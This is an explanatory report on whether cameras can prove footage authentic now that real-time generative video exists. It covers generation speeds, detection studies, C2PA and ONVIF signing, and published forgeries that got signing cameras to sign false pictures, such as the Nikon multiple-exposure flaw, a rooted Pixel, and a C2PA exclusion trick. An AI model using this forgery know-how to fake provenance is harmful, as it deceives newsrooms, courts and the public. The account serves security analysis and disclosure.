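# Can cameras prove what they saw once real-time generative video exists?

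## What would a camera have to prove, and what has real-time generation changed?

Video authentication means establishing where footage came from and whether anyone has changed it since. Courts, newsrooms, insurers and police all depend on it. For most of the history of film, faking convincing footage of an event took a studio and a lot of money, so footage that looked real usually was. Generative models, programs that learn from large collections of video and then produce new video from a description or a still picture, have removed most of that cost. Some can now generate video as fast as it plays.

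*Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, a review by Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026), distinguishes whether a clip looks fake from where it came from. Provenance, a record of a file's origin and of what people and software did to it afterwards, addresses the second question. It can remain reliable even when nothing in the picture shows whether it is fake.

### The claims inside "real"

Take a thirty-second clip of a flooded street with the caption "Our town this morning". Someone who calls it real is usually asserting five things at once:

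1. The picture data came from a physical sensor and not from a generative model.
2. Nobody altered the recording afterwards.
3. The camera recorded it at the stated time and place.
4. The scene in front of the lens was genuine, neither staged nor playing on a screen.
5. The caption is true.

Genuine footage can easily carry a false caption. For example, a caption can present ten-year-old footage of a flood in one town as a new flood in another, even though the camera recorded a real event and nobody has altered the file. Gazis and colleagues class this as contextual distortion, separate from impersonating a person or fabricating an event. Tests for synthetic pixels won't catch it because the clip has none.

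The claim about alteration also needs care, because every digital camera alters its pictures. An image signal processor, the hardware and software that turn raw sensor readings into a viewable image, sharpens, denoises and compresses each frame before anyone sees it. Editors then crop and correct colour. A newsroom or court wants a record of these changes so that it can judge whether any of them altered what the clip shows.

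A camera can provide good evidence about whether footage came from its sensor and whether it was altered later. Its evidence about time and place is weaker, because its clock and location reading depend on settings or signals that its owner may be able to influence. It can provide little evidence about whether a scene was staged, since an untampered camera pointed at a screen makes an authentic recording of that screen, and it can't show whether a caption is true.

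### Video made while someone watches

In *How Real-Time Video Generation Is Changing Online Interaction* (2026), Runway, which sells such systems, defines real-time generation as synthesizing video live, frame by frame, in response to user input. This gives a model only about 33 milliseconds for each frame at 30 frames a second, or about 42 milliseconds at 24 frames a second.

Most real-time systems keep up by producing several frames in one step, so a high frame rate doesn't guarantee a short delay. *FastFrames* (Chou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apple and Cornell, gives the example of a model that makes a 30-frame clip in one second. It runs at 30 frames a second, but the user waits a second to see any response. People start to notice a delay at roughly 50 to 60 milliseconds, so the team aimed for less than 50.

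The fastest model comparable to Chou and colleagues' needed 272 milliseconds per step on one B200, a data-centre graphics processor from Nvidia. Its main network works on a compressed form of the video, making two passes to turn noise into the next piece and a third to update its memory of earlier frames. Each pass takes about 42 milliseconds, and a separate decoder then spends 147 milliseconds turning the result into pixels. Chou and colleagues replaced the decoder with one that takes about 1 millisecond, replaced the memory pass with a small network that takes about 2, and cut each remaining pass to 16.4. A step now takes 36 milliseconds and yields four frames, or about 110 frames a second. Most of the original delay came from the decoder and the memory pass, and the model without them scored level with the slower one on a standard quality benchmark.

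Other groups have made different trade-offs. *Back to Pixels* (2026) describes a model that follows camera movements and outputs single frames, and *ABot-World-0* (2026) describes an explorable scene that runs on a desktop machine. Runway's Characters turns one still picture into a video character that can hold a conversation. Its 57-billion-parameter model once needed eight H100 processors per conversation and now needs four, according to gen-ai.news' *Real-Time Video at Batch Size One* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the timings in *Runway突破实时视频生成瓶颈* (2026). The remaining systems alter live video of a real person. The system in *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the face, while the one in *EditaLive! Unified Character Video Editing for Live Streaming* (Li, Pun and colleagues, 2026) changes clothing, hair or the whole style of the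 figure. Decart advertises that its *Lucy 2.5* can swap whole characters and surroundings during a stream.

| Source | What it produces | Picture | Frames per second | Delay | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chou and colleagues, small model | Scene from text | 832×480 | about 110 | 36 ms | One B200 |
| Chou and colleagues, large model | Scene from text | 832×480 | about 89 | 45 ms | Eight B200s |
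| *Back to Pixels* | Scene under camera control | 864×480 | faster than playback | 34 ms | One B200 |
| *ABot-World-0* | Interactive scene | 720p | up to 16 | 1.2 s | One RTX 5090 (desktop) |
| 凤凰网, on Runway | Talking character | 704×1088 | 24 | 147 ms per four-frame step | Four H100s |
| Luo and colleagues | Live face replacement | Face region only | 21 | 1.8 s | One RTX 4090 (desktop) |
| Li and colleagues | Live change of appearance | Trained at 480p | 14.5 | 0.83 s | One H100 |
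| Decart | Live change of person or scene | 1080p | 30 | under 40 ms | Not published |

The Decart row relies on marketing pages. Decart dates Lucy 2.5 to July 2026 and already offers a successor, and the delay is its figure for live editing in general. The other rows come from measurements in technical papers, which show that developers still give up resolution and reliability. As late as June 2026, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) described streaming generators in *Ultra Flash* as confined to about 480p, before presenting a faster high-resolution system of their own. Li and colleagues judged that their editor carried out the requested change in 72% of cases, against at most 43% for faster rivals.

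The delay in face replacement is partly a choice. Luo and colleagues' method collects a batch of frames before processing them, which keeps the picture steady for up to ten minutes. An older technique in their comparison processes each frame separately. It ran at almost 29 frames a second with a delay of 0.05 seconds on the same desktop card, but the result was less realistic. Viewers of a broadcast would not notice a lag of 1.8 seconds, though it would be awkward in a conversation.

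Several of these systems are commercial services, but Apple offers the larger of its two models for download under its own research licence (*FastFrames-L*), and the smaller one is also available. Anyone can copy and run the trained parameters of such open-weight models, and their makers have no control over what happens to the output.

Viewers used to find some reassurance in a live feed that reacted to events, because a forger had no time to fabricate it as they could a recorded clip. Real-time generation removes that reassurance because a synthetic figure can answer a question within a fraction of a second. This is why fraud on live calls has become a concern in its own right.

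### How well people and software tell the difference

The most careful recent test of ordinary viewers is *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026). In November 2025, 973 American adults each watched 18 silent clips, half of them synthetic. The clips came from 21 pairs, each matching a genuine clip with a synthetic one on the same everyday subject, such as cooking or melting glaciers. Nobody saw both versions of a subject. The synthetic clips were made with OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants correctly judged whether a clip was genuine 62.5% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. They did about as well on genuine clips (63.5%) as on synthetic ones (61.5%), so they mistook more than a third of the genuine footage for synthetic. The quarter who performed worst got 45% right but had expected to get 59%.

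Percentages like these depend on the choice of clips, and the team picked its final set after a pilot test. In a smaller study, *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) had 87 people judge 36 clips, and average accuracy was similar at 60%. But viewers spotted 79% of the clips that a model had animated from a still picture and only 43% of those made from text alone. They also did badly on real footage of natural scenery, judging it correctly 48% of the time.

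Conditions online are worse than in either experiment, since platforms compress video again each time someone reposts it. Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, assembled 10,000 videos to study this problem. About 70% are wholly or partly synthetic, and more than half the source material shows subjects such as crime, disaster and war. The team measured how six platforms compress uploads, then put every video through between one and twenty simulated rounds of compression. On a sample of 22 clips, 225 people correctly judged whether a clip was real or fake 54.7% of the time, while calling every clip fake would have scored 54.5%. The 13 specialists among them did no better than the students.

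Liu and colleagues also ran 18 automatic detectors over the full collection and measured how many fakes each caught at a false positive rate of 1%, meaning that it labeled 1% of genuine videos as fake. The best caught 14% of the fakes. If a platform received a million videos, 10,000 of them fake, that detector would flag about 1,400 of the fakes and 9,900 genuine videos, so about seven in eight flagged videos would be genuine.

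The researchers traced the failure to compression and unfamiliar footage. One detector that relies on fine traces in the pixels had an AUC of 0.93 on clean files but fell to nearly 0.5 within five rounds of compression. (AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine clip, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) Another dropped from 0.74 to 0.63 before any compression because the generators and subjects were new to it.

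*Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) presents a detector with better results. Its AUC averages about 0.97 across four generators and hardly changes after moderate compression. On a second collection of videos, its AUC stays above 0.92 under the strongest compression tried. But those tests compressed each video only once, and one of the four generators, Veo 2, is two years old. A detector with a respectable AUC can also catch few fakes at low false positive rates. In Liu and colleagues' test, the detector with the highest AUC, 0.69, caught 1.3% of fakes at a 1% false positive rate.

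The harder problem is making a detector work across different generators. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports results for seven detectors on nine sources of fabricated crisis footage. In 26 of the 63 combinations, AUC fell below 0.5, which means the detector usually rated a genuine clip as more likely to be fake than a fabricated one. A detector may well be excellent on the generators it was trained on, but a viewer with one clip of unknown origin cannot tell whether it came from one of them.

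Errors on genuine footage also cause harm. Gazis and colleagues describe the "liar's dividend", the advantage a public figure gains by dismissing an authentic recording as AI. Someone with a genuine recording needs positive evidence that a camera made it, which better detection of fakes would not provide.

### Three ways to establish origin

In capture signing, a camera uses a secret key to sign footage as it records. The key is ideally kept in secure hardware, a chip or part of a chip that can use the key without revealing it. Anyone can later check the signature and learn which device or manufacturer it comes from. The main open standard for such data is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and viewers may see it labeled Content Credentials. The method needs a camera built for it, so it can't verify footage from the billions of devices already in use.

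Sensor noise, by contrast, is present whether or not the manufacturer planned for it. Each pixel on a sensor responds to light slightly differently, and this fixed pattern, called photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU), leaves a faint trace in everything the sensor records. An examiner who has the camera, or enough pictures known to come from it, can estimate the pattern and look for it in a disputed clip. A match is evidence that this particular sensor recorded the clip.

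In watermarking, the company that runs a generator places an imperceptible signal in everything the model makes, and a matching detector recognises it later. Google, for instance, marks Veo 3's output with a watermark called SynthID. A watermark can only prove that footage is synthetic, whereas capture signing and sensor noise are meant to prove that it is real.

A missing watermark does not prove that a clip came from a camera. The generator may never have added one, someone may have removed that step from an open-weight model, later processing may have damaged the signal, or the detector may look for a different company's mark. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of 100 clips are synthetic and that a detector finds marks in 30 of those 50. Of the 70 clips without a detected mark, 20 are synthetic. For those 70, the check has lowered the chance that a clip is synthetic from one in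 two to two in seven, which is useful but far short of proof. The check will lower that chance less as more people use generators that add no mark.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

Capture signing uses tools from cryptography, including the hash, a fixed-length number that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single pixel gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file to match a given hash. This lets a short hash stand in for the whole video.

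A digital signature ties that hash to the holder of a private key, which stays secret inside the camera. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but that key doesn't help them produce new signatures.

A toy example with small numbers shows how signing works. Suppose the hash of the flood clip is 4. In RSA, a long-established signature scheme, the camera's public key could be the pair 3 and 33, and its private key the number 7. To sign, the camera raises 4 to the 7th power, which is 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature, which is sent with the clip. A newsroom raises 16 to the 3rd power, which is 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. It also computes the hash of the file it received. If that is also 4, the signature is valid. If someone has cut two seconds out of the clip, the file might hash to 5 while the signature still gives 4, so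 the check fails. The check also fails if a platform merely re-encodes the clip.

Numbers this small don't protect the secret, because anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the 7. Real RSA keys use numbers more than 600 digits long, which nobody has managed to factor. Other schemes use different arithmetic but keep the same two roles.

The signature matches a certain public key, but that doesn't show whose key it is, because anyone with a laptop can make a pair of keys. The newsroom therefore also needs a certificate, a signed document that ties a public key to a device, product or organisation and can usually be traced to the camera's manufacturer. The newsroom checks the certificate's signature in the same way, then checks that the issuer is on its trust list, the list of issuers whose certificates it accepts. If every check passes, the newsroom knows that a key certified for a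 camera signed exactly these bytes. The bytes may still not have begun as light on that camera's sensor if the key could be used to sign other data.

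## How does a camera sign a video, and what does the signature cover?

A camera's signature covers whatever data its software passes to the signing key. Several stages of processing lie between the sensor and that data, and their order determines what the signature can prove. Suppose a camera that follows the C2PA standard records ten seconds of the flooded street:

1. The sensor turns the light falling on each pixel into a number.
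2. The image signal processor turns those numbers into colour pictures.
3. An encoder compresses the pictures. It stores an occasional frame in full and describes most of the others as changes from their neighbours.
4. The camera's software computes a hash of the compressed video.
5. The software prepares a manifest, the block of C2PA data that lists claims about the file and includes the hash.
6. Secure hardware signs the manifest's contents with the private key.
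7. The camera obtains a trusted timestamp, a signed statement by a time service that certain data existed by a given moment, and stores the finished manifest in the file.
8. Later, a newsroom's software recomputes the hash, checks the signature and looks for the certificate's issuer on its trust list.

In version 2.3 of the standard, which C2PA (2026) published in January, the signature covers the video indirectly. The camera writes a set of statements, called assertions, about details such as its model and location. One assertion holds the hash of the video. The camera then hashes every assertion and lists the results in a data structure called a claim, which the secure hardware signs. If someone changes the video, it no longer matches its hash. If they also change the hash, that assertion no longer matches the claim, and changing the claim makes the signature invalid.

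The secure hardware signs a short piece of data and never handles the video, so it cannot check whether the pictures came from a sensor. For that, the signature relies on the camera's other hardware and software working as designed through the first five steps.

Google's and Sony's cameras must sign after the encoder has run, because a C2PA hash covers the bytes of the finished file. The main standard for surveillance cameras also works on encoded video. By the time video is encoded, the image signal processor has changed the picture, sometimes a great deal. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, created the label "Computational Capture" for pictures that an algorithm helped to produce, and Google's Pixel 10 phone attaches it to photos. The manifest in C2PA's camera example contains no raw sensor readings, so a verifier cannot check what the processor did.

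### What C2PA means by "valid"

C2PA grades a manifest as well-formed, valid or trusted. A well-formed manifest follows the rules of the format. A valid manifest is also correctly signed, with a certificate that was in force at the time of signing and that its issuer has not revoked. A trusted manifest is a valid one whose certificate comes from an issuer on the verifier's trust list. The verifier separately checks the video against its hash.

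Anyone can set up as an issuer and certify their own key. The resulting manifest can be valid, but it is trusted only if the verifier accepts that issuer. C2PA requires verifiers to accept the issuers on its list and lets them add others, so two newsrooms can get different results for the same file.

Even a trusted manifest may contain false statements. C2PA's guiding principles limit the standard to checking that assertions belong to the file and are "correctly formed, and free from tampering". Viewers have to decide for themselves whether to believe the assertions.

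A valid signature does not prove where a video was recorded. Cameras often write GPS coordinates into a file's ordinary metadata. If the hash covers that metadata, any later change to the coordinates can be detected, but C2PA does not hold the signer responsible for their accuracy. The signer takes responsibility only by including the location among the assertions it marks as its own. Even then, a verifier learns only that the camera reported that location.

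The signer is a device or a piece of software, not a person. In version 2.0, C2PA narrowed its trust model to the products that generate and sign claims. A photographer can add a separate identity statement, whose reliability depends on the system that issued it.

Certificates expire, but footage may matter for decades. A trusted timestamp lets a verifier confirm much later that the camera signed the video while its certificate was valid. C2PA keeps a separate list of accepted time services. A camera without a connection can record its own time, but verifiers don't use that time when they check the certificate. C2PA's guidance for developers also allows someone to add a timestamp later to prove that the file existed by that time.

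A timestamp gives the latest date on which the camera could have made the recording. If someone reposts a video of last year's flood with a caption saying it happened this morning, a surviving timestamp from last year shows that the caption is false.

### Ten seconds of video in ten groups

A photo needs only one hash. C2PA also allows a single hash for an ordinary MP4 video, but the verifier then needs the whole file, and one damaged byte makes the check fail without showing where the damage is. For MP4 files stored in fragments, the standard allows the pieces to be hashed separately.

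Google's open-source code for C2PA video arranges such hashes in a Merkle tree. The software hashes each piece of video, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until only one, the top hash, remains. With ten pieces, a verifier can check any one of them against the top hash using that piece and at most four other hashes, without the other nine pieces.

The clearest description of signing in segments comes from ONVIF, an industry body that sets standards so that networked surveillance cameras and recording software from different manufacturers work together. Under its *Media Signing Specification* (2026), the camera signs each group of frames that begins with a complete frame. At 30 frames a second, the ten-second flood clip has 300 frames. If the encoder stores a complete frame once a second, those frames form ten groups of 30.

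For each group, the camera first hashes the complete frame. Call the result A, for anchor. It then hashes each of the other 29 frames, joins each result to A and hashes the pair. For the second frame, F₂, this gives:

h₂ = H(A, H(F₂))

Here H is the hash function. The camera now has a list of 30 hashes, A and h₂ to h₃₀, and hashes the whole list into a single group hash. It puts the list and the group hash into a record with the group's start and end times, a running number and the anchor of the previous group. The secure hardware signs a hash of this record. With a common 32-byte hash, the ten lists add 9,600 bytes to the clip.

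Ordinary video players ignore these records, so signed video plays normally. Signing takes time, so the camera usually inserts the record for one group into the stream while recording the next group.

The table below compares the results for this clip with those for a C2PA file that has one hash for the whole video. It assumes that each frame is one unit in the encoded stream and that the camera includes the full lists of hashes.

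| What happened to the clip | ONVIF result | C2PA result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Authentic | Video matches its manifest |
| Someone altered frame 100 | Group 4 not authentic, mismatch at frame 100 | Mismatch, location unknown |
| Frame 100 is missing | Group 4 authentic with missing data | Mismatch, location unknown |
| Someone kept groups 4 to 7 and their records | Authentic | Mismatch, unless the editing software added a new manifest |
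| A platform re-encoded it and dropped the signing data | Not signed | No manifest |
| A platform re-encoded it and kept the old signing data | Not authentic | Mismatch |

Frame 100 is in group 4, which runs from frame 91 to frame 120. When the group hash fails, the verifier goes through the list and finds 29 matches and one mismatch. The data for frames 101 to 120 still match, but those frames may also look different on screen because the decoder can build them from frame 100. If someone altered frame 91, the anchor, all 30 hashes in the group would fail, along with the link stored in the record for group 5.

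ONVIF included the list of hashes so that a lost packet would not invalidate everything around it. But a frame lost on a poor network and one that somebody deleted to hide an event can produce the same result, "authentic with missing NAL units" (the units into which an encoder divides video). Someone who reads only the word "authentic" could overlook a deletion. Cameras can also leave out the list to save data, and then any missing frame makes the whole group fail verification.

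Trimming works because each group has its own signature. The shortened clip still verifies if the software copies the camera's certificates and the record for group 7, which may sit among the frames of group 8. Without that record, the last second cannot be verified, and *Signed video*, a developer guide from the surveillance camera manufacturer Axis, suggests telling viewers so. The verifier also cannot check the link from group 4 to group 3, because group 3 has been cut. If someone instead removed groups 5 and 6 and joined 4 to 7, both the link and the running number would reveal the gap.

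An editor has to cut between groups of frames. A clip that began at frame 100 would lack the complete frame needed to display its first frame, so the editor must either start at frame 91 or encode the video again.

With a whole-file C2PA hash, even a careful trim produces a file that the camera never signed. Editing software that supports the standard adds a second manifest, which describes the change and refers to the camera's manifest. Google Photos, for example, adds edits to the existing record of a signed photo or video and signs again. The verifier can still check the signature on the camera's manifest, but it can compare the new file only with the editing software's hash. A newsroom must trust that the software described the edit correctly, or ask for the original.

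Platforms routinely re-encode videos, which changes the data of every frame. C2PA's partial remedy is the soft binding, a fingerprint computed from the content or an invisible watermark. It can help a newsroom with a re-encoded copy find the stored manifest for the original. It does not prove that the copy is unaltered, because a method that tolerates compression can also tolerate other changes. C2PA therefore forbids using it in place of the exact hash.

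The two standards also differ on sound. An MP4 file normally stores sound and picture in the same block of data, so a C2PA hash of that block covers both. ONVIF doesn't sign the sound, so if someone replaced a witness's voice in a surveillance clip, the verifier would still report the pictures as authentic.

### Google's Pixel 10

Google designed its system for photos, and most of the published detail concerns the steps before the camera signs anything. Google issues the certificates itself, and first requires attestation, a signed statement by hardware about the state of the device or software that is using it. As Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, explain, this lets Google check that:

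- the request comes from a genuine phone that started up with a certified version of Android
- the phone's software has recent security updates
- the app asking for a certificate is one that Google has registered
- the private key originated inside the phone's security chip, the Titan M2.

Someone who later views the photo has to trust Google at every stage, because Google builds the phone, writes the camera app, makes these checks and issues the certificate. Lynch and Hanna also acknowledge that the security of any claim depends on the integrity of the app and the operating system. Even if the chip protects the key, compromised software may still be able to get signatures from it.

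A Pixel uses each key and certificate for only one photo. If a phone reused its key, anyone could link a picture that its owner posted under their own name to one they posted anonymously. Google also issues certificates without requiring a user account and says it keeps no logs of IP addresses that could identify the user. The drawback is that a newsroom can't use the signatures to establish that two pictures came from the same phone, only that each came from a genuine Pixel.

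The Pixel 10 can also issue its own trusted timestamps. It keeps a second clock in a secure part of the system, separate from the one its owner can set. The phone synchronises this clock while online and keeps it running offline as long as the phone stays powered on. A photo taken out of signal range can therefore still be verified after its certificate expires.

C2PA assesses designs like this through a conformance programme with two assurance levels. The Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry group that promotes Content Credentials, defines the assurance level in *C2PA conformance program* as the degree of confidence that what a product signs reflects its intended behaviour. Applicants submit a description of their security design, including how they generate and store keys. Level 2 requires hardware-backed key storage and up-to-date evidence about the device's security, while Level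 1 is more flexible, according to *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide from the certificate seller SSL.com.

The signing certificate includes the level, so verification software can read it. An individual device may receive a lower level than the maximum for its product. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* announced at the programme's launch that the Pixel 10 was the first device to reach Level 2.

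### Sony and surveillance cameras

Sony began offering signed video to news organisations on 30 October 2025, describing it as the first camera authenticity service for video to follow the C2PA standard (Sony, 2025). The service started with five models: the Alpha 1 II, Alpha 9 III, FX3, FX30 and PXW-Z300. Sony planned to add three more Alpha cameras from November 2025 or later and a fourth from 2026. Besides having a supported camera, the user must install a signing licence that lasts one year.

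Sony's verification site handles photos and video. Its trim function extracts part of a long recording while keeping the signatures, so an editor can check a short passage without processing the whole file. Segment hashes would make this possible, though Sony doesn't explain its method in the announcement. For most of these cameras, the site can also check depth information, which is meant to show that the subject was a real object.

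Sony says a successful check confirms that one of its cameras captured the footage and that AI did not generate it. A valid signature supports that conclusion only if the camera signed nothing but what its sensor recorded.

ONVIF's design can identify a particular camera. *Partnering to Protect Global Video Authenticity Standards* (ONVIF, 2025) describes a separate key for each camera, and the signed data can include the camera's serial number, manufacturer and software version. An owner such as a police force can also install its own key. The camera then uses the manufacturer's key to sign a record containing the certificates for both keys.

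The video carries most of the certificates needed to check it, but ONVIF has no central trust list, so whoever runs the verification software must obtain and install the manufacturer's top-level certificate. The start and end times come from the camera, and no time service confirms them, so they are only as reliable as the camera's clock.

ONVIF's media signing specification supports the claim that nobody has manipulated a video since the device transmitted it. In its answers for police and lawyers, ONVIF's *Media Signing Add-on* goes further and states that signing proves the video is unaltered since it left the sensor. But the specification allows signing by stand-alone encoders, which can compress pictures that arrive by cable from a separate camera, and the signature cannot show what happened to the pictures on the way. The specification also leaves unsigned some decoder settings that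 ONVIF acknowledges can affect the picture. Axis cameras already offer a signing feature, which users have to switch on, and Axis' *Signed Video* claims only that it shows the video is unaltered since the camera transmitted it.

ONVIF first published the specification in December 2024. The programme that will let manufacturers claim conformance is still a release candidate, a near-final version for testing. ONVIF expects to complete it at the end of 2026.

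### Phones that sign video

At launch, the Pixel 10's camera signed only JPEG photos. In a 2026 announcement that traeai reposted, Google said it would extend signing to video on the Pixel 8, 9 and 10 "in the coming weeks". TechSpot's *Google is making AI images easier to create* (2026) reported the same plan from Google's I/O conference.

Google's help pages now describe how its Photos app handles signed videos, which suggests that video signing has arrived, but it is unclear whether every eligible phone has it. As of late 2026, it is also unconfirmed whether the built-in camera apps on Samsung and Apple phones sign videos. Google's Level 2 rating was for the camera app on the Pixel 10, so the Pixel 8 and 9 may not meet the same standard.

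## How have signing cameras been made to sign false pictures?

Several people have obtained valid camera signatures on false pictures without learning a secret key. In each case the cryptography worked correctly, but the signed data either came from somewhere other than the camera's sensor or did not include the picture.

### Nikon's multiple exposures

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025, as a beta feature in a software update, and confirmed a fault eight days later. The photographer Adam Horshack had found the fault in multiple exposure, a feature that blends several shots into one. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* explained that the feature accepted a picture from a different camera, and that the Z6III signed the result even if that picture was unsigned.

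Horshack's first example was a graphic with the words "Hacked by Horshack!" Nothing visible in it came from the signing camera, but the Content Authenticity Initiative's verification site accepted it. Within weeks, he also got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone*, the signed image was an exact digital copy of the generated picture, so he hadn't just photographed a screen.

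Nikon assumed that any picture reaching the signing step had come from the camera's own sensor. That was true of ordinary photographs but not of composites. heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* noted that Horshack bypassed the cryptography without cracking it. He called features such as compositing "soft targets". A manufacturer has to find every such feature before it can rely on the signature, including those its engineers designed years earlier without signing in mind.

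Nikon first told PetaPixel that it was investigating. It then suspended the service, apologised to users and revoked the certificates it had issued. Horshack thought Nikon had done "everything they possibly could" to deal with the flaw quickly.

The repair has taken much longer. PetaPixel suggested that the camera could refuse to use unsigned pictures in a composite, and Horshack that it could leave composites unsigned. *Content Inauthentication*, a commentary on the affair, called the fix "probably pretty simple". But the service was still off a year later, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026). Nikon updated the camera's software again in October 2026, but the list of changes in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) includes nothing about signing.

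### A phone that passes every check

Nikon could trace its problem to one feature, but the security researcher David Buchanan found a more general weakness in Android phones. The camera app depends on the operating system, which an attacker may be able to take over.

*C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026), published on 25 August, presents two forgeries. One is an AI-generated picture whose valid signature falsely identifies it as an unedited photo from Google's Pixel camera app. The other is a synthetic video that YouTube labelled "Captured with a camera". YouTube tells viewers that this label confirms a video's origin and that nobody has altered its sound or picture.

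The attestation that Google requires before it issues a certificate describes the phone's state at startup. It can't reliably detect later changes. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the running system can gain root access, which means control over the whole operating system, without making the attestation false. Google's servers then still issue certificates to the phone.

The phone's security chip signs whatever the operating system submits on behalf of the camera app. Buchanan now controlled the operating system and could have false pictures signed without extracting the private key from the chip. Google had assumed that a phone that passes attestation is still running the software Google certified.

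Buchanan chose Android because it had the strongest rating. Lynch and Hanna had written that a mobile app could reach C2PA's Level 2 only on Android. However, Buchanan reports testing the software method himself on the Pixel 8a and 9a, while Google announced its Level 2 rating for the Pixel 10. His argument about attestation also covers the Pixel 10, but a demonstration on that phone would make his case stronger.

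Buchanan made his first forgeries by physically interfering with a phone's hardware, and later used software flaws, which were more convenient. Google can fix software with an update, but it mostly can't fix chips in phones that people already own, so Buchanan considers C2PA on Android broken in a way that "cannot be realistically patched". The evidence for this is mixed. His original hardware method still worked on Pixels in August, but it had stopped working on a cheap Samsung phone after a security update. Software can evidently block some physical attacks, although Buchanan doubts that it will do so well enough in practice.

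Buchanan wrote that the companies concerned had known about the problems for at least 90 days. The label disappeared from his YouTube video the day he published, presumably because Google removed it by hand, and he posted another video. Google does not appear to have publicly answered his argument. Lynch and Hanna's earlier caveat about the app and the operating system was accurate, but they made it in a technical post, and someone looking at a label on YouTube would have no reason to know about it.

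### Patches and the speed of discovery

Google defends against software flaws mainly by fixing them and then refusing certificates to phones that lack the update. This works only once an update exists. When Buchanan published his forgeries, anyone could download a working exploit for fully updated Pixels. He said this was partly because large language models were helping people find such flaws faster than Google could ship patches.

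Google Threat Intelligence Group saw the same trend in software generally, and concluded in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) that AI was measurably changing how fast people find and exploit vulnerabilities. Greig (2026) reported in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, and that attackers exploited 141 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. That is about 18 a month, up from fewer than 11.

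These totals cover software of every kind, and many of the disclosures came from people trying to make it safer. The group also attributed the growth in attacks mainly to flaws that already had patches. It thought attackers might be using AI to compare old and new versions of a program and work out what a patch had fixed. Attestation helps against such attacks because Google can require the update. But requiring it as soon as the patch appears would cut off honest owners who haven't installed it yet.

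The evidence about Android is thinner. *24 Sicherheitslücken in Android* (2026) describes 24 vulnerabilities that researchers found with an AI system from GitHub's security team. Arghire (2026), in *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, reported that the November update fixed more than 200, but one can't tell from that total how many AI helped to find. Kovacs (2026), in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*, reported that flaws discovered by AI are more likely to let an attacker run code remotely. Remote attacks are a serious danger to phone users in general, but they matter less here because a forger can use their own phone.

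Patches still take months. Google's team of vulnerability researchers, Project Zero, reported a serious flaw in the Pixel 10 on 24 November 2025, and Google patched it 71 days later. The researcher who reported it called this notably fast. None of the researcher's earlier reports of bugs in Android drivers, the software that operates hardware, had led to a patch within 90 days.

A simple model shows why the rate of discovery matters. Suppose that attackers learn of *n* usable flaws a year at random times, and that each stays open for 71 days. The share of the year in which at least one is open is:

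1 − e^(−71*n*/365)

An attacker could forge signatures about 32% of the time if there were two flaws a year, and 54% of the time if there were four. With four, Google would have to halve its patching time to return to 32%. The flaw rates are invented, and the model assumes that attackers learn of each flaw when Google does. Buchanan expects governments and phone forensics companies to find flaws earlier and keep them secret, which would leave the flaws open for longer.

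AI also helps defenders find and fix flaws. If Android contains a limited number of serious flaws, faster discovery could eventually make its phones safer, but disclosures were still at their peak in August 2026. Most security updates protect an owner who wants to install them, whereas the owner of a signing camera may be a forger, who can choose a vulnerable model and leave it without updates for as long as Google continues to issue certificates to it.

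### A valid timestamp on an altered picture

A trusted timestamp may not limit what someone can do with a compromised phone, even though it comes from an independent service. In October 2026, *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* (Buchanan, 2026) presented a photo of a lottery ticket with the winning numbers for the EuroMillions draw of 28 August. The photo had a valid signature and a valid timestamp from hours before the draw. Buchanan had photographed a real ticket on the day of the draw and changed the numbers once he knew the result, making no effort to hide the editing.

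The time service worked correctly. The mistake was to assume that a valid signature, and with it the timestamp, must cover what the viewer sees. C2PA allows a manifest to list exclusions, which are parts of the file that the hash leaves out. Buchanan, who could already sign whatever he liked, signed a manifest that excluded the picture itself. The timestamp covered the signature, the signature covered the claim, and the claim led to a hash that covered none of the picture. He could therefore change the picture later without affecting any of them, and none of the verification tools he tried reported anything unusual.

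C2PA can't simply forbid exclusions. If a manifest is stored inside a file, its hash can't cover the manifest itself, because writing the hash there would change the data being hashed. Some file formats, such as PNG, cause a similar problem because they contain checksums, short numbers that help software notice accidental damage. Software can't calculate one of these checksums until it has added the signature, but without an exclusion the signature would have to cover that checksum.

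Verifiers could easily reject a manifest that excludes the whole file. Small exclusions are harder to judge because changing a few bytes can be harmless in one part of a file but alter the picture's whole appearance in another. Buchanan proposes that C2PA specify exactly which parts of each file format a manifest may exclude and require verifiers to enforce the list.

The general risk was already known. Neal Krawetz, a forensic analyst and longstanding critic of the standard, included it in a list of flaws in June 2025. In slides from an earlier talk, in *Authenticity from the attacker's perspective*, Krawetz pointed out that C2PA did not require a signature to cover the entire file. Buchanan's contribution was to show what a dishonest signer could do deliberately.

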